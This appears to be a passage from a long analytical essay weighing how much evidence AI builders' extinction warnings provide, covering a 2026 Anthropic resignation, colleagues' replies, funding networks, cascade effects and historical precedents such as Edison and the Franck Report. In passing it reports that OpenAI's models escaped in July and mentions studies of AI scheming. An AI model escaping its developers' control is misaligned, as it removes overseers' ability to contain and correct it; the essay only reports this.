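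Coxon accused his two employers of different failings in the posts announcing his resignation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, he wrote, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they did not trust anyone else to do it responsibly. He expected that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to the posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He also denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, writing that executives and senior researchers, if anything, toned it down for the press.

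Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, not fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Paddo adds that Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares. Critics said he had been there for only six weeks. Either way, he left with no Anthropic shares, about ten weeks before the company went public at $1.5 trillion. How much he gave up is not public.

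He kept his shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but his warning went against that financial interest too. He accused both companies, and a ban on improving models would presumably have reduced the value of his shares.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His concern was that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. His admission that he had not seen safety compromised makes him more believable, because a former employee who only wanted to damage the company would probably have claimed to have seen wrongdoing. It also means that his central charge is a prediction about how the company will behave rather than an eyewitness account of recklessness.

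Several colleagues publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Paddo reported that Marks and another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was now needed.

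These replies confirm that many people building AI think it could kill everyone, which is the part of Coxon's message that colleagues were best placed to check. Paddo compares the replies to a disclosure, since people can dismiss one person who leaves but not the head of alignment research. However, the people who replied disclosed a belief without giving new evidence for it.

Dario Amodei did not defend his company against Coxon's general charge, and told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he accused the industry of lying about the risks for too long. The day before the interview, he had published his essay on pacing AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing down for even a year or two before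 models reached critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

Amodei and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's criticism of the commercial race but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. An agreed slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. Amodei therefore gave up far less by agreeing with Coxon than Coxon had by resigning, so his agreement should count for less.

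### What people gain by leaving

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng lists several rewards for frightening people about AI. Besides the familiar gains to companies, he says individuals can gain attention, and those who help bring in new rules can then sell companies the means to comply. Ng says he has seen people begin with mild statements, receive praise and become more alarmist. He adds that people feel obliged to stay consistent with a position once they have taken it publicly.

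Leaving a lab with a warning can bring rewards. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says Coxon went from obscurity to being a notable critic of AI "literally overnight", and within five days he was on national television. Paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, which suggests that he had spoken to the newspaper in advance, as a sincere person who wanted to be heard would also do.

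Kokotajlo began a new career as an AI forecaster, and Leike found another employer. Amodei gained the most. He says in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* that he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' sincerity, and that working for such people means contributing to "something bad". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he and Anthropic's other founders quit OpenAI in 2021. Nobody could have known then how valuable Anthropic would become, so its success does not prove that they left for money. But employees who leave today have seen that success and know that investors will fund people with a reputation for caution.

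Ng's psychological account explains people's later statements better than their first warning. The wish to stay consistent can explain why someone who resigned over AI keeps giving interviews about extinction, but not why that person resigned. Coxon had no public reputation to live up to. Ng himself cautions that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess, and writes that he prefers to argue about policies.

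A rich person who gives up another year's salary by resigning sacrifices less than someone in Kokotajlo's position. Axios observes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably owned their shares by then. But rich people have less need of whatever a warning might earn them, and those who still own shares in an AI company could lose money if governments listen to them.

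The sacrifice that matters is what a person expected to lose minus what they expected to gain, and it varies a great deal. From what is publicly known, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was the largest single sacrifice and is the strongest evidence of sincerity. Hinton's and Leike's departures are weaker evidence of this kind. Coxon's is in between, because he gave up shares that could have become very valuable but could also hope to gain an audience.

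### How many would leave anyway

The 53% estimate in the example assumes that the listener chose one builder beforehand and then watched what that builder did. But journalists report on whoever resigns, and few people hear about the thousands who went to work as usual.

In a large enough workforce, somebody will almost certainly resign in alarm whether or not there is any danger. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and there is no danger, but each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 99%. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from a headline about one such resignation.

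The number of leavers is more informative. If there were no danger, the company in this example should expect about five employees to leave in alarm. If the danger were real and gave each employee a 1 in 100 chance of leaving in alarm, it should expect about 50. A listener who counted three would have good reason to feel reassured. On these invented figures, fewer than about 20 leavers would be evidence of safety, and more would be evidence of danger. Real employees talk to one another, so one resignation can set off others, and a cluster is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

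Nobody appears to have published the share of employees who leave frontier labs in alarm. Newspaper stories are a poor way to estimate it, because some worried employees leave quietly and are never counted. Other people leave with a public warning about something else, as Zoë Hitzig did in February 2026, when she resigned from OpenAI and wrote that its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated.

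In August 2024 Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI had lost nearly half of the employees who knew most about the subject, far more than anyone would expect if only a few nervous individuals were leaving.

The safety staff who left OpenAI were not a random sample of informed people. Many had presumably taken the job because they already feared AI. The staff also had reasons to leave besides fear of extinction. OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman the previous November, and the team had complained about computing power. Kokotajlo, who supplied the figures, had also left and become a critic. The departures are good evidence that something was wrong with how OpenAI treated safety work, but weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, since people would also leave a badly run safety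 team if the danger were moderate.

### People who share the alarm and stay

Most of the AI builders who say they are worried have not resigned, including more than a thousand employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions. Newport's objection, that people who believe in the danger should stop building AI, applies to those who stay as well as to their employers.

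Marks, like company leaders, said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep the companies building. Amodei told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if every relevant player, including hostile countries, agreed to it and others could verify their compliance. Nolan reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe, which would give safety researchers a reason to stay where those models are. Hubinger wrote that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best".

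This reasoning can be sound. If a researcher expects rivals to build superintelligence anyway, and thinks that working inside a careful lab slightly lowers the risk, then resigning would raise the risk. The greater the danger, the more that slight reduction is worth. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. But anyone who enjoys a well-paid and interesting job could give the same reasons. Frightened and unworried researchers would both often stay, so staying is weak evidence of whether a researcher is frightened.

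Remarks by people who stay can be more revealing. Under the reasoning in *Williamson*, Hubinger's two best-known remarks should be judged separately. His estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is a personal forecast, and it fits the image of a company that markets itself as the cautious one. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and is not clearly on track to get one, concerns the work he is responsible for. Few managers announce, weeks before their company sells shares, that their own department has not solved its main problem. The statement would be stronger evidence if it had put his job at risk, but Amodei's agreement with Coxon a few days later suggests that it did not. An unsolved problem may also help a manager win staff and money. Still, Hubinger is much better placed to know whether a plan exists than how likely extinction is.

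Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority could be stronger evidence than any single resignation that inside knowledge causes alarm, because senior staff usually see more unreleased models and private test results. At Anthropic, though, the most senior people include founders who were already worried when they left OpenAI in 2021, so seniority there may partly reflect how long someone has been worried. An anonymous survey across several labs could separate the two explanations by comparing recent recruits who have seen unreleased models with those who have not.

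## How shared beliefs, funding and publicity shape the alarm

People who feared superintelligence helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, years before any of those companies had a system that could hurt anyone. The third reading of the alarm is that the builders are sincere but learned their fear from one another. If worried founders hired people who shared their worry, and took money from donors who did too, then a thousand frightened employees may be repeating one old idea rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

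### Founders who were already worried

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had reached that conclusion more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

DeepMind's founders found their first investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superintelligence. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor, Peter Thiel. But the founders did not all think alike. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, quotes his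 judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI as well. In a February 2023 tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to accelerate AGI, and that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The praise was also a jab, because Yudkowsky had been accusing people like Altman of endangering humanity. Still, the claim about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's history.

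Altman's essays from early 2015, collected in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, show where he was getting his ideas before OpenAI existed. He called Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also based his concern on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he had learned how often programs reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thanked the people who had read his drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. The other readers included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who was about to become one of the main funders of work on AI risk.

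The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, already knew each other and had not reached their conclusion separately. Eight years earlier, one had helped edit the other's essay on the subject. Anthropic's early money came from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led the next.

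The founders then chose their staff, and Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. His interviews could both turn away people who thought the idea absurd and spread the worry to people who had never considered it.

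Selection of this kind can give a lab a high share of worried staff even if nobody there learns anything worrying. Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 AI graduates fear superintelligence, and that a lab attracts half of them but only one in twenty of the others (the numbers are invented). The lab will employ 250 worried people and 475 others, so more than a third of its staff will be worried, compared with 5% of all graduates. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the worried staff had been frightened by seeing unreleased models.

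### Forums, grants and friendships

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues trace a longer path into the labs. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads research papers that other members have posted there. The researchers argue that several overlapping communities, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions keep it together.

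Ahmed's team describe how this community works but do not test whether its members are right about AI. They think people need to understand how the community fuses moral convictions with factual claims before judging those claims.

The community once had little money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's at about $1 million each. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell and is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticises the community for being closed.

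According to Transformer, a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for many of the programmes that train new safety researchers. Many of these researchers work, live and date within a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The article warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. It quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming by AI systems are repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. Most of these studies come from a small set of people who already expect AI to be dangerous, so they may be too quick to see a rogue motive in a model's behaviour.

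METR, whose reviews supply much of the outside evidence about Anthropic's private data, belongs to the same circle. Transformer notes that its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and that it has hired people from organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties make METR a less independent check than an auditor without them. But it concluded that the current risk was low and that Anthropic's case for this was inadequate, so its findings do not seem to favour either the company or the alarmists.

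The funders questioned what the theorists told them. Open Philanthropy wrote that GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI risk informally with Yudkowsky's institute. They also studied an online debate in which scientists and writers attacked Bostrom's book. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of the institute and advised people not to donate to it. He later came to think that the danger deserved large sums. By Goldman's standard, his change of mind adds some weight to the theorists' case, because he had looked for flaws and was willing to publish the ones he found.

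Some funding also discourages alarm. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was 32 times as large as that $205 million, and its investors were paying for progress. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Lab employees may learn to fear AI from their friends, but their employers have reasons not to publish those fears.

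### Critics of the community

Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres have attacked the beliefs behind the drive to build AGI, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. These include effective altruism; transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings; and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this drive come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They think people in these movements use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

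Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, focuses more on money and publicity. She argues that a few wealthy effective altruists funded the network of organisations that made extinction a news story, and that campaigners tested which messages about AI would alarm people most. If she is right, this helps explain why the public hears so much about extinction, but it doesn't show that the campaigners are wrong, since health charities also test their messages.

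Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees with Gebru and Torres that people in Silicon Valley who disagree fiercely about AI often share assumptions that an outsider would find strange, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon be very different from the present. But people can share the assumptions behind a debate without sharing an ideology, just as Republicans and Democrats both accept elections. Gebru and Torres put Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, in the same bundle as Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if it is delayed.

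Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it without any special concern for people in the distant future, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is right about extinction within a reader's own lifetime. Longtermism matters more when the probability of extinction is tiny, because a person who counts trillions of possible future lives may care about a risk that others would ignore.

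The shared assumptions lead people to expect that AI will become extremely powerful, but they don't fully explain the alarm, since Andreessen holds many of them and isn't afraid. To expect catastrophe, a person must also believe that people will fail to control such a system.

Gebru and Torres distrust the people warning about AI, but they also think trying to build AGI is dangerous. They urge researchers to stop and to work instead on well-defined tasks for which people can develop safety procedures. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent.

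### Counting witnesses who are not independent

If many people rely on the same assumption and it is false, they will all be wrong together. Statistics gives a way to work out how much this reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ² (a measure of how far the estimates typically miss), and the average correlation between two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in the group's average is then:

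σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For a group of *m* people whose errors are unrelated, it is σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the larger group's:

effective number of witnesses = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Aletihad's *Over 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026) reported that 1,171 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The table shows how many independent opinions those signatures would equal at different levels of correlation between the signers' views.

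| Average correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number of witnesses among 1,171 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | about 92 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

Even a modest correlation, ρ, between signers' views removes nearly all the value of a long list, because the effective number of independent signers can't exceed 1/ρ however many people sign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher count the day after the letter appeared, and Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 at the start of August. If ρ is 0.1, the 153 people who signed between the counts of 1,171 and 1,324 raised the effective number from 9.92 to 9.93.

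Nobody knows the true value of ρ. Measuring it would require the signers' estimates on many questions with known answers, and no such set of questions exists for catastrophes. The formula also applies to averages of numerical estimates, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* gave none. The figures of 10 and 2 therefore illustrate how much dependence can reduce the effective size of a group, but they don't measure how much evidence the letter provides.

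In the earlier example, one builder's warning had a likelihood ratio of 3, so by Bayes' rule it raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%. A warning from a second builder who had judged the question independently would multiply the odds by 3 again, from 3:9 to 9:9, raising the estimate to 50%. If the second builder always repeated the first, the estimate would stay at 25%. A warning from a colleague who reads the same forums but also runs their own experiments would raise it to somewhere between the two.

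For this reason, some signatures are stronger evidence than others. The community's recruiting is less likely to explain an employee's worry at Meta than at Anthropic, because Yann LeCun, who ridicules the fear of extinction, led Meta's AI research for years. Evan Hubinger's estimate adds less to Yudkowsky's than an outsider's would, because Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic.

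Agreement among sceptics should be discounted too. According to TIME, most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast for 2028 when he made it. They had learned from similar teachers and were working with similarly weak systems, so their agreement was probably no stronger evidence than a few independent opinions. Shared errors can also lead people to underestimate a technology's power, as nearly every group in the forecasting record did with AI.

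### Hinton, Bengio and the late converts

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are hard to explain as products of this community. They spent decades developing neural networks before the leading labs existed, and they built their reputations without the community's forums or fellowships. Legg told TIME that both men used to think his forecast was "pretty crazy". In 2023 they abruptly changed their minds and began predicting human-level AI within five to twenty years.

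Hinton had heard the argument long before it persuaded him. The LessWrong review quotes a conversation in which he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

In interviews in 2023, Hinton gave reasons from his own field for his alarm. Many copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then share what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that make up the network, which human brains cannot do. Language models also seemed to hold far more general knowledge than any person, despite having far fewer connections than a brain, so Hinton began to suspect that their method of learning was better than the brain's. Bengio was surprised that ChatGPT handled language so well so soon. He has also written that researchers like him found it hard to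 face the possibility that their life's work might do harm.

These reasons support the knowledge reading, because understanding them takes some grasp of how neural networks learn. But they mainly concern how capable AI will become. Hinton has relied on more general arguments about whether people could control it, such as the claim that less intelligent things never control more intelligent ones. The LessWrong reviewer answers that a parasite can control a mouse and that cats train people to feed them. These examples offer little reassurance, since people did not evolve alongside AI as the parasite did alongside the mouse. Still, an expert on neural networks has no special authority on this question.

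Hinton's and Bengio's views are not fully independent, because the two have been close colleagues for decades and changed their minds about AI's dangers within months of each other. But LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same new models and was not alarmed, so friendship and common training did not lead all three to the same view.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that concern about extinction is a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concern goes back decades, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Krueger is right about the history, which is good evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear, but not against the claim that it spread socially,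 because an older belief has had more time to spread.

Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work inside, compared academics' suspicion of them to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An AI researcher who joined them in those years was going against most of the profession, but could still have been following a smaller group. For a young researcher in Berkeley, that group might have included most of their friends.

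Members of the community also disagree about the size of the danger. Legg told TIME that researchers had already dealt with some of the difficulties early theorists foresaw, such as making AI understand human values, and that many pessimists had not considered this. He put the chance of solving the technical problem of AI safety by 2028 at 70%. If the belief had spread only by imitation, people who started from the same books would be less likely to disagree in this way.

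### Why one resignation drew 100 million views

Social influence also affects the public, and in September 2026 it did so very quickly. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process, called an availability cascade, that may help explain this. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The more often they hear about a danger, the more plausible it seems, so more of them talk about it, and others hear about it even more often.

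Some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and may know more than they do, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others repeat the belief to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think, in what they call a reputational cascade. Either kind of cascade can stay within a small group, such as activists with a common aim.

An informational cascade can mislead people who are all reasoning sensibly. Suppose people announce one after another whether a technology is dangerous. Danger and safety look equally likely at the start, and each person has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If the first two people follow their own clues and say "dangerous", the third should agree even if the third clue points to safety, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree on the basis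 of only two clues. If the technology is safe, the first two clues have a 1 in 9 chance of both being wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein point out that people with a lot of information of their own can resist a cascade. Some lab employees have such information about what current models can do, but most people who read Jacob Coxon's resignation post had none.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the audiences for three resignations.

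| Who resigned | When | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post drew more than 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's, although Leike and Sharma had held more senior jobs. The counts cover different lengths of time. Lichtenberg wrongly treats the 100 million views as accounts that were telling the world something, since one user can produce several views and may open a post without agreeing with it.

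Some of the difference came from the posts themselves. Coxon accused two famous companies and had senior colleagues on his side, whereas Sharma's letter was vague. After OpenAI's models escaped in July, readers could also connect Coxon's warning to a real event.

Lichtenberg thinks the public's mood had changed as well. Americans were divided fairly evenly about data centres until February and March 2026, when polls first found a majority against them. By September, 64% of respondents to one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The public already resented AI companies, so it was receptive to the claim that they were reckless. But anger about electricity bills doesn't teach people whether anyone can control superintelligence, so the response of this part of Coxon's audience isn't evidence about the risk of extinction.

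The cascade describes the public better than AI researchers, since Grace's surveys found no jump in researchers' fear after ChatGPT appeared. A local cascade inside the labs is still possible. An anonymous survey could help detect a reputational cascade, because people who only repeat what their colleagues expect should report less worry when nobody can identify them.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade, whether from selfish motives, altruistic ones or both. PauseAI fits this description, and so do companies that publicise the benefits of AI. Such campaigns sometimes spread false beliefs that lead to wasteful laws, but Kuran and Sunstein think they often do good by getting the public to discuss a serious problem it had ignored.

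### Moral panic or epistemic community

In *Moral Panics* (1994), the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda distinguished three accounts of how panics start. In the grassroots account, a fear arises among ordinary people, and politicians and journalists respond to it. In the elite-engineered account, powerful people deliberately stir up fear to draw attention away from problems whose solution would harm their interests. In the interest-group account, organisations between the elite and the general public, such as professional bodies, churches and campaign groups, promote a fear that serves their purposes, though they often sincerely share it.

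Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts who press a government to act. Peter Haas defined it in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He had studied the scientists who helped persuade Mediterranean governments to cooperate against pollution. Ahmed and her colleagues use the term more loosely, without requiring that anyone outside the group recognise its members as experts.

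| Account | Facts it fits | Facts it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Grassroots | Opposition to data centres; polls showing that most people think AI is moving too fast | Theorists and builders feared extinction long before the public took any interest |
| Elite-engineered | Company leaders who warn while selling AI, and who resist some rules on present harms | The fear is older than the companies; many technology chiefs play it down; talk of extinction has not reduced worry about present harms |
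| Interest-group | Donors who pay for campaigns, fellowships and research; the series of open letters | Hinton and Bengio did not need the money or the attention |
| Epistemic community | Shared theories and policy aims among people in labs, universities and government | Experts of equal standing, such as LeCun, reject the theory; most academics long refused to recognise the group |

Different accounts fit different periods. Before 2023, the people raising the alarm are best described as a would-be epistemic community that lacked recognition. They gained some when Hinton and Bengio joined, but never the agreement across the field that would make them a good example of Haas's idea. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought the grassroots and interest-group accounts worked best together, with the public supplying the energy and organised groups directing it. That is close to what happened in September 2026,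 when people who were already angry with AI companies heard from researchers who had worried about extinction for years. The elite-engineered account is the weakest of the four for the alarm as a whole, although it may be right about particular executives.

The role of friends, donors and publicity in spreading alarm about AI doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because true beliefs also spread this way. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of availability cascades include both McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights.

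## How earlier warnings by scientists and engineers turned out

Some earlier warnings are old enough to check against later evidence. The people who made comic books and films seldom raised the alarm about them, but scientists and engineers have warned about electricity, atomic bombs, genetic engineering and nuclear reactors. They usually made several claims at once, some of which proved more accurate than others. Assessing each claim separately, as *Williamson* requires judges to do with remarks, therefore works better than asking whether a person was right.

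### Edison and alternating current

Thomas Edison's company began lighting part of New York in 1882 with direct current, which flows in one direction, at about 110 volts. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, and because heat loss rises with the square of the current, the same wire loses a hundredth as much energy as heat. At his low voltage, Edison needed thick copper wires and a power station within about a mile of every customer. George Westinghouse entered the market in 1886 with alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. By the end of 1887, Westinghouse had 68 power stations to Edison's 121.

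Edison thought alternating current was dangerous before he campaigned against it. In November 1886 he wrote to a colleague, "Just as certain as death Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months". He had little reason to bluff in a private letter to a colleague. In December 1887 he wrote to Alfred Porter Southwick, a dentist who wanted New York to execute criminals by electricity. Edison said he would gladly help to abolish capital punishment, but that the state should use the most humane method while it lasted, and he recommended using Westinghouse's machines.

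The campaign became less scrupulous. Harold Brown, a New York engineer, borrowed space in Edison's laboratory to test the two currents on stray dogs. At a public demonstration in July 1888, a dog survived direct current at up to 1,000 volts and then died at 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened it, so Brown killed three more dogs with alternating current alone. He denied working for Edison. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed letters stolen from his office. They showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for the state's first electric chair.

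That October a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, touched a live wire and died above a crowded Manhattan street. Three days later Lloyd Stephens Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed Edison for an article. According to Edison's letter to Bryce, which repeats the telegrams, Bryce wanted it quickly because the public would soon "have forgotten too much" to give even Edison's word full weight.

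In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison cited nearly a hundred deaths and proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts. He wanted to ban alternating currents entirely, calling them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". He denied wanting a monopoly, and pointed out that his company owned the patents for a complete alternating-current system but that he had persuaded the company not to sell it. That was a fair point, but Westinghouse was undercutting the direct-current system Edison had invented, and a ban would have rescued Edison's system.

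Historians at Rutgers University who edit Edison's papers think some of his motives were plainly self-serving. They also think he sincerely believed that alternating current did more damage to living cells than direct current, and that high voltage of any kind did not belong in wires above public streets. They count at least five deaths from high-voltage lines in New York in the last four months of 1889. Westinghouse replied that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in a year, compared with five accidental electrocutions, which suggested that the danger was relatively small but did not disprove it.

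Later research supported Edison's claim that alternating current was more dangerous to the body. For a shock that lasts longer than a heartbeat, it takes roughly three or four times as much direct current as ordinary alternating current to cause a fatal heart rhythm. But he was wrong that burying the wires would only move the deaths into houses and shops. Cities buried them, and engineers made them much safer. Physics World credits "good old engineering" with making what people had called the death current safe. Alternating current was also cheaper over long distances, so new utilities chose it. Edison left the lighting business in 1892, when his company merged with a rival. In 1908 he told the son of a transformer pioneer, "Tell your father I was wrong."

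People who dismissed Edison's warnings about alternating current because he stood to profit were wrong about the hazard. But accepting the ban he wanted would have meant giving up the cheapest way to bring electricity to most homes. Leaders of AI companies also have commercial motives, but they are warning about the kind of product they sell, whereas Edison was condemning his competitors' product.

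### The atomic scientists

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If splitting an atom released neutrons that split further atoms, the process could grow into an explosion. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing their research on uranium, but a French team published anyway. That summer Szilard helped write Albert Einstein's letter telling President Roosevelt that nuclear bombs might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in them.

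Szilard was right about the physics, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The scientists who built the American bomb later wrote that their main motive had been their certainty that the Germans were working on one, so a sincere warning by well-informed people had helped to create the weapon they feared.

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were worried about what would come next. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces their protest to a briefing on June 2, when the physicist Arthur Compton told the staff what the government's advisers had concluded about the bomb. Nine days later a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished its reply. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but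 to demonstrate it first on a desert or barren island and then seek international control.

The committee's case rested on forecasts, most of which people can now check.

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |
| They might draw even in eight to ten years | The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, but had far fewer weapons than the United States until the 1970s |
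| Neither secrecy nor control of uranium would prevent an arms race | Neither did |
| Within ten years, a bomb weighing under a ton could destroy more than ten square miles | The United States exploded a hydrogen device about 500 times as powerful as the 1945 bombs in 1952, though it weighed far more than a ton |
| An arms race would probably lead to a nuclear war | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki |

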